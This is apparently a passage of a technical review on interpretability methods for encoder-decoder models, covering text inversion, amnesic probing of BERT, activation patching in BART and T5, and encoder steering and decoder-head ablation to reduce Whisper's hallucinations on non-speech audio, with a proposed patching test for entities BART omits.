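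Vec2Text also has an advantage over an ordinary decoder because it can run the encoder again on its own guesses. With unlimited guesses, this would recover the text from any encoder that gives each text its own vector. When Vec2Text recovers a name, that is good evidence that the name is still in the vector, but much weaker evidence that a decoder could have found it in a single pass.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested decoders that work in a single pass, on passages of 512 tokens. A new decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens from the last vector of a small transformer trained to predict the next word, barely more than from an untrained network (4.7%). This could mean that the vector contains little information about the passage, or that the new decoder learned badly. Badger therefore ran a control with autoencoders, which are encoders trained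 together with a decoder to reproduce their input.

| Tokens recovered from an autoencoder's vector | Original decoder | New decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 43.3% | 33.5% |
| Masked mixer (a design without attention) | 91.8% | 77.0% |

Badger concludes that retraining doesn't substantially underestimate the content. The losses are smaller by the paper's entropy-based measure, but the new decoders still missed 10 to 15 points' worth of tokens that the original decoders had recovered. The equivalent control for BART would be to check how often a new decoder recovers the entities that BART did mention.

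### Three tests on one missing country

Nobody seems to have run all three tests on the same omission. The possible results for Turkey in the Atasoy graph would be as follows.

| | Turkey found | Turkey not found |
|---|---|---|
| DecoderLens, layers 1 to 11 | Later encoder layers made BART's decoder less likely to write the country | No conclusion |
| Forced scoring, top layer | BART's decoder can extract the country from $H$ | BART's decoder can't extract it at that point in the text |
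| New decoder, top layer | Some decoder can extract the country from $H$ | Probably a loss in the encoder, if the new decoder does recover the countries that BART mentioned |

Istanbul alone may be enough to guess Turkey, so the researcher should also run the other two tests on the copy of the graph that has Norway instead. If the new decoder writes "Norway" for the copy and "Turkey" for the original, it must be using the encoder output. The decoder's training targets should be lists of the triples, since human descriptions may leave out a redundant country.

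Suppose the new decoder finds the country but $\Delta$ is close to zero wherever a country would fit. The encoder output then contains Turkey in a form that the new decoder can use but BART's own decoder can't. We can fairly call this a decoder failure, although retraining either the encoder or the decoder might fix it.

If $\Delta$ is large, BART's decoder could extract the country, but another token was more probable at the crucial step. The encoder therefore didn't erase Turkey, but it may have marked the country as unimportant, much as the last layers of the logic model helped to remove variables that didn't matter. This would be more plausible if the DecoderLens text named Turkey at layer 9 and omitted it at layer 12. The decoder may also have learned to stop after the city without any such mark. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to change the vectors and check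 whether Turkey reappears in the output.

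## Changing the encoder's vectors to test for a cause

If something in the encoder output makes BART leave out Turkey, changing it should lead BART to include Turkey. Researchers call a deliberate change to a model's internal vectors an intervention. They can delete a property from the vectors, copy in vectors from another run (patching), or push the vectors in a chosen direction (steering).

### Removal, patching and steering

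Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, it should do worse at the task once the property is gone. They train a linear classifier to predict the property and then delete the direction it relies on. For a direction $w$ of length one, this means

$$h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

so that $h'\cdot w=0$ and the classifier has nothing left to go on. Another classifier may find the same property in a different direction, so they repeat the procedure until a newly trained one does barely better than always guessing the most common class.

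The experiment deleted directions from the vectors in BERT's top layer, just before the step that predicts a word. Deleting any directions can do damage, so a control deleted the same number at random.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Word prediction, intact | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
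| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase quite well, but BERT predicted words just as well with that information deleted. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion. However, when BERT had to predict words hidden from its input, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did.

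The random control matters most when a property takes up many directions. Deleting grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and cut word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but random deletion on that scale alone cut it to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues also supplied the correct labels as extra input and retrained the final step. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the deletion had done little harm beyond removing that information. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%.

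The same method could test a failure probe. If BART omits as many entities as before after the researcher deletes the probe's direction, the decoder didn't depend on that signal. However, the method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and a decoder might still extract information that a linear classifier can't find.

Patching replaces vectors from one run with vectors from another. Glazer and colleagues write it as

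$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{orig}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{ref}}$$

where $a_{\text{orig}}$ is the output of some component on the input of interest and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is its output on a reference input. With $\alpha=1$ the replacement is complete. If the text then changes towards what the reference input would have produced, the copied vectors contain something that the rest of the model uses. Putting zeros in place of the reference is called ablation, and it tests whether the model needs the component at all.

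Steering adds the same vector $v$ at every position:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

Usually $v$ is the difference between the average vectors of two groups, such as inputs the model handles well and inputs it handles badly. Steering tests whether moving the encoder's vectors in that direction is enough to change the output. A large $\alpha$ can push the vectors far outside the range the decoder was trained on, and the output may then change because the decoder no longer works properly.

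### Emptying a beaker

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) patched the encoder output of BART and T5. They had fine-tuned both models to write the next instruction in texts that first describe the contents of several beakers and then give instructions for draining, pouring or mixing them. An instruction to pour from an empty beaker would be inconsistent with the text.

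They made two texts with the same opening description, the first ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the second with an instruction to drain the second beaker. In the encoder output for the first text, they replaced the vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. The words at those positions are identical in both texts, so the vectors can differ only because self-attention mixed in the later instruction. No input text corresponds to the patched output, but if the models track the beakers, the patched output should represent both as empty.

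| Instructions consistent with both beakers being empty | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output for draining the first beaker | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Encoder output for draining the second beaker | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Patched encoder output | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The decoder received no vectors from the sentence about draining the second beaker, so the increase must come from the patched description. But the patch also reduced how often BART's instructions were consistent with an empty first beaker, from 96.2% to 86.7%, even though it left that beaker's vectors unchanged.

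This is clear evidence that BART's decoder uses what the encoder stores at an entity's own positions. It isn't evidence about omissions, because the models were behaving correctly before the patch. Li and colleagues leave open whether errors in these vectors cause the models' mistakes.

### Whisper on recordings without speech

The best-studied case of intervening on an actual failure involves hallucination, not omission. Whisper often writes text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples in which Whisper transcribed a rooster as "i'm the best" and a jackhammer as "thank you".

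In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict and prevent these errors from the encoder. They collected 61,896 clips of noise and everyday sounds for training and 26,963 for testing. For Whisper large-v3, a linear failure probe on the encoder's time-averaged vectors had a test AUROC of 0.77, averaged over all encoder layers, and the last layers did better. The probe's scores on all five test sets are identical to those of a probe trained on only part of the data, which may be a copying error. A similar probe on sparse features of the same vectors reached 0.80.

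Aparin and colleagues counted a clip as a hallucination whenever Whisper's default confidence filter kept its transcript, without checking the transcript itself. The filter discards a transcript if the decoder starts by giving a probability above 0.6 that the recording contains no speech, and the tokens it then writes have an average log-probability below −1.0. The probe therefore predicts how confident the decoder will be, which is closely related to hallucination on clips that really contain no speech. But at least 1,100 of the test clips had labels for speech, music or human sounds, so some of the "invented" words may have been real.

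Whisper's confidence values are poor at identifying hallucinations when somebody is speaking. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used human annotations of 3,611 Whisper transcripts of real speech, 858 of which contained hallucinations. A classifier that used the confidence values, including a measure of repetitiveness, had an F1 of only 23.6%. Results based on the filter may therefore not apply to sentences that Whisper invents in the middle of a conversation.

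In the steering experiment, Aparin and colleagues subtracted the average vector for clips that led to hallucinations from the average for the other clips, then added twice the difference to every vector in the encoder's last layer. The hallucination rate fell only from 86.88% to 82.37%, while the word error rate on clear English speech nearly doubled. Evidently, a direction can distinguish two groups of clips without strongly affecting the decoder.

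### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

They had much more success with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. It computes the feature values $z$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. For Whisper large-v3 the list has 10,240 features, eight times the length of $h$, and only 50 are active at a time. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible under this restriction. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, whereas a single number in $h$ usually mixes several.

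Aparin and colleagues chose the ten features with the largest weights in their hallucination probe. They raised the features that predicted a correct rejection and lowered those that predicted a hallucination:

$$z'=z+\alpha\,s\odot\bar z$$

Each entry of $s$ is 1, −1 or 0, where 0 leaves the feature unchanged. Because $\bar z$ contains each feature's average value, the other features move in proportion to their usual size. The vector rebuilt from $z'$ then replaces the original.

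| Change to the encoder of Whisper large-v3 | Hallucination rate | Word errors, clear English | Character errors, Chinese (FLEURS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
| Mean difference, layer 32 | 82.37% | 4.11% | 5.62% |
| Ten features, layer 26 | 55.46% | 2.27% | 21.47% |
| Ten features, layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 42.87% |
| Ten features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% |

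Steering two layers gave the lowest hallucination rate, but steering the last layer alone came within two points of it and did less damage. The damage to Chinese is severe in both cases. (The mean difference seems to improve Chinese, but on a second Chinese test set it raised the error rate from 10.54% to 14.21%.)

The autoencoder causes part of the increase in errors, even without steering. When Aparin and colleagues rebuilt the vectors without changing any feature, Chinese errors rose to 19.09% and English errors to 6.55%, averaged over layers. They suspect the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. Rebuilding also lowered the hallucination rate to 78.73%, so it may account for some of the apparent benefit of steering. Steering at layer 32 would be most fairly compared with rebuilding at layer 32, but they report only the average over layers.

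A hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. In the smaller Whisper model, steering 25 features in the first encoder layer cut the rate from 72.63% to 0.89%. But it also wrecked the model, raising the word error rate on clear English to 124%, which means more errors than there were words. Steering at layer 32 is clearly more selective, at least for English. But Aparin and colleagues didn't compare it with moving ten randomly chosen features by the same amount, so it's hard to tell how much the choice of features mattered.

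### Repairs in the decoder

Interventions on Whisper's decoder reduce the same errors. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off the decoder's self-attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention step) by number, apparently in all layers at once. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced the share of clips for which Whisper large-v3 wrote text from 99.97% to 24.10% on UrbanSound8K, a collection of street noises. They then restored the heads and fine-tuned only these three on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts, which lowered the share to 15.51% and barely affected speech recognition.

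Fine-tuning the whole decoder on the same noise cut the rate to 0.01%, but the word error rate on speech rose to 100%. The model had apparently learned to write nothing useful for any recording.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala deleted directions from the vectors in Whisper's decoder, much as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. They subtracted the vectors for clips that Whisper correctly rejected from those for clips on which it hallucinated, and took the four main directions of difference at layer 28. They deleted these directions either for every recording or only when Whisper already gave at least a 5% probability that there was no speech.

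| Change to Whisper large-v3 | Text for UrbanSound8K clips, before | After | Word errors on clear English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer ten encoder features at layers 26 and 32 | 95.98% | 19.88% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Switch off three decoder heads | 99.97% | 24.10% | 2.12% | 3.57% |
| Fine-tune three decoder heads | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Delete four decoder directions, when speech is doubtful | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
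| Delete four decoder directions, always | 76.08% | 0.87% | 4.06% | 12.95% |

The rates before the changes differ because the studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues count any text at all, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count text that survives Whisper's filter, and Aparin and colleagues count clips that pass the filter by their rule. The last two rows therefore can't be ranked against the others. Deleting the directions works largely by raising the no-speech probability, so the existing filter discards more transcripts, including those of real speech. Always deleting the directions raised the share of clear English recordings that Whisper discarded from 0.04% to 10.5%.

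Wang and colleagues conclude that three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations, but this figure measures how much one particular change helps, not the heads' share of responsibility. Steering the encoder features cut the hallucination rate from 95.98% to 19.88%, so by the same reasoning those features would account for 79% of the hallucinations, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

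Steering the encoder's vector and fine-tuning the decoder can both fix the same error. Suppose the decoder writes text whenever $w\cdot h>b$, with $b=2$, and a recording of a jackhammer gives $w\cdot h=3$. Steering $h$ so that $w\cdot h=1$ removes the text, and so does fine-tuning that raises $b$ to 4. To decide whether the encoder's value was too high or the decoder's threshold too low, we'd need an independent standard for what one of them should have been.

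Aparin and colleagues conclude more cautiously that hallucinations are not only a decoder problem but are "already reflected" in the encoder's vectors. This is true, but under greedy decoding it would be true wherever the fault was.

Evidence also suggests that the encoder preserves the distinction between speech and noise. Glazer and colleagues probed Whisper's decoder at the last token of the transcript and separated speech from non-speech recordings with 100% accuracy in layers 10 to 28, even though they focused on noises that Whisper transcribed as words. Any information about a recording in the decoder's vectors must have come through the encoder output. However, the speech and the noise came from different collections, so the probe may have used differences in recording quality. If this result holds up, the encoder had already passed on what the decoder needed. Steering the encoder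 still helped, so a successful repair there doesn't have to supply missing information.

Other decoder probes detect errors but don't show where they began, because the decoder's vectors also depend on the encoder's output. Glazer and colleagues used a probe at decoder layer 22 to tell Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst with 93.4% accuracy. Jasiński and colleagues trained a recurrent classifier on the sequence of decoder vectors and reached an AUROC of 0.85 on their human-labelled test set. Most of the hallucinations that the classifier and two text-based detectors all missed were single inserted words such as "was".

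*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) locates the fault in Whisper's weights rather than in the procedure that picks tokens, but doesn't attribute it specifically to the encoder or the decoder. It also shows that a standard accuracy test can miss damage to a model. Among the models it compared, the one that hallucinated least on non-speech audio wrote text for 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for the original Whisper. That model matched the original on LibriSpeech, but it deleted 58% of repeated speech and recovered the fewest phrases that were really spoken. The paper's remedy was to add to the training data spoken versions of 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote text for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%.

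### Misheard words and repetition loops

Glazer and colleagues used patching to study a different error, in which Whisper replaces an unlikely word with a likely one. They synthesised 700 sentences containing an unlikely word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them. The researchers then ran Whisper on white noise and copied the resulting activations into components of the encoder or decoder while it processed each of these sentences.

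| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the error | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored by some patch | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

For Whisper, the totals imply that 120 sentences could be repaired by changing vectors in either the encoder or the decoder, ten only by changing them in the encoder, and six only by changing them in the decoder. Glazer and colleagues call this direct evidence that the influence of context originates in the encoder, but the decoder figures would support the same claim about the decoder almost as well.

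The percentages also depend on how many patches they tried, which they don't report. The totals suggest that a sentence counted as restored if at least one patch worked. Whisper large-v3 has 32 encoder layers with two components each and 32 decoder layers with three, which makes 64 possible patches in the encoder and 96 in the decoder before counting single attention heads. If each encoder patch had only a 3% chance of restoring the word, and the chances were independent, the share of sentences restored by at least one would be

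$$1-(1-0.03)^{64}\approx 0.86$$

The chances surely aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration. But almost any disturbance could help. If "rice" is slightly more probable than "lice", and no other word comes close, lowering the probability of "rice" will often leave "lice" in first place. A useful control would be to apply the same patches to the 547 sentences without the error and count how often they turn a correct word into a wrong one. Another would be to choose the best patch on half of the sentences and report its success on the other half.

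It is still quite plausible that the encoder contributes expectations about words, since its self-attention covers the whole recording, but the patching results don't show how large that contribution is.

The results for repetition loops are more specific. Glazer and colleagues took 102 recordings that make Whisper repeat itself and replaced the activations of each decoder component with activations from clean speech or with zeros. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. The same changes to self-attention and the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect, so general disturbance of the decoder is unlikely to explain the result.

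This result doesn't rule out the encoder as the cause. Glazer and colleagues didn't patch the encoder in this experiment, and a problem in the encoder output would enter the decoder through cross-attention. Unsuitable encoder vectors can start such loops, since Whisper produced repetitive text when its decoder was given vectors from intermediate encoder layers. To separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's, they could patch only the keys and values, which come from the encoder output, and then only the queries, which come from the decoder.

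### A patching test for omitted entities

Nobody seems to have tried changing the encoder's vectors for omitted entities. BART is sensitive to the order of the triples, which makes this convenient to test. A researcher could put the triple about Turkey first in the Atasoy graph and try all 24 orders of the other four, which keeps the facts and the positions of Turkey's tokens the same. If only some of the resulting texts name Turkey, the researcher could copy vectors from a run that names it into one that omits it.

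Let $H^{+}$ be the encoder output from a run that names Turkey, $H^{-}$ the output from one that omits it, and $S$ the positions of Turkey's tokens. The patched encoder output is

$$\tilde H_i=\begin{cases}H^{+}_i & \text{if } i\in S\\ H^{-}_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The decoder then writes a new text from $\tilde H$. Copying all of $H^{+}$ would prove nothing, because greedy decoding would reproduce the successful text. The experiment is informative only if a small patch is enough to make the new text successful.

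Before testing omissions, the researcher should confirm that the method works on BART. If the text names Turkey, replacing the vectors for "Turkey" with those for "Norway" should make BART write "Norway". The experiment on beakers suggests that this would often succeed. The patch may need to cover more tokens, though, because self-attention spreads information between them. In a second set of texts, about rooms and objects, Li and colleagues could detect an entity's state almost as well from other entities' tokens as from its own.

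The main comparison then needs several patches, all applied to the same failed runs.

| Vectors copied into the failed run | What it tests if Turkey returns |
|---|---|
| Turkey's, from a run that names Turkey | Whether Turkey's own vectors make the difference |
| Turkey's, from another run that omits Turkey | Whether any exchange of these vectors has the same effect |
| Another entity's, from a run that names Turkey | Whether a change elsewhere in the graph is enough |
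| All except Turkey's, from a run that names Turkey | Whether the cause lies in the rest of the encoder output |

The researcher must copy another entity's vectors onto that same entity's tokens, even though its position has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 runs failed. Copying Turkey's vectors from a successful run restores the country in 90 of them, and copying them from another failed run restores it in 30. The researcher should report the difference, 60 of 200 runs or 30 percentage points, rather than the full 45%. The reverse patch, from a failed run into a successful one, should make Turkey disappear more often than its own control does.

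A positive result would show that the encoder represents Turkey differently in the two runs and that the difference affects the decoder's output. It wouldn't show that the encoder had erased the country. If a content probe on $H^{-}$ still distinguishes Turkey from Norway, the encoder has probably marked the country as unimportant rather than erased it.

The failure probe's direction $w$ needs a test of its own, because the probe may have found only a trace of something like rarity. Setting the vectors' component along $w$ to zero might make them unusual in another way, so it would be better to give them the average value $m$ for entities that BART mentions:

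$$h'=h+(m-h\cdot w)\,w$$

If shifting the encoder's vectors along the probe's direction makes omissions less frequent, and shifts of the same length in random directions don't, then the decoder responds to what the probe found. If omissions stay as frequent as before, the probe probably detected something that accompanies omissions without causing them.

The researcher should also check each edit for damage. An edit that makes BART write longer texts would bring back some omitted entities by accident, so the researcher should count lost entities, misspelt names and unsupported additions as well as restored countries. The researcher should also run the edit on graphs that BART already describes in full, where it should change very little, and on graphs without Turkey, where it should not make BART mention Turkey. The researcher should choose the patch size, the layer and the strength of any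 steering on one set of graphs and test them once on another, keeping all orders of a graph in the same set.

The test could also fail to isolate any small group of vectors. If Turkey reappears in the output only when the patch covers most of the graph, the omission probably depends on how BART combines the triples rather than on the vectors for Turkey alone.
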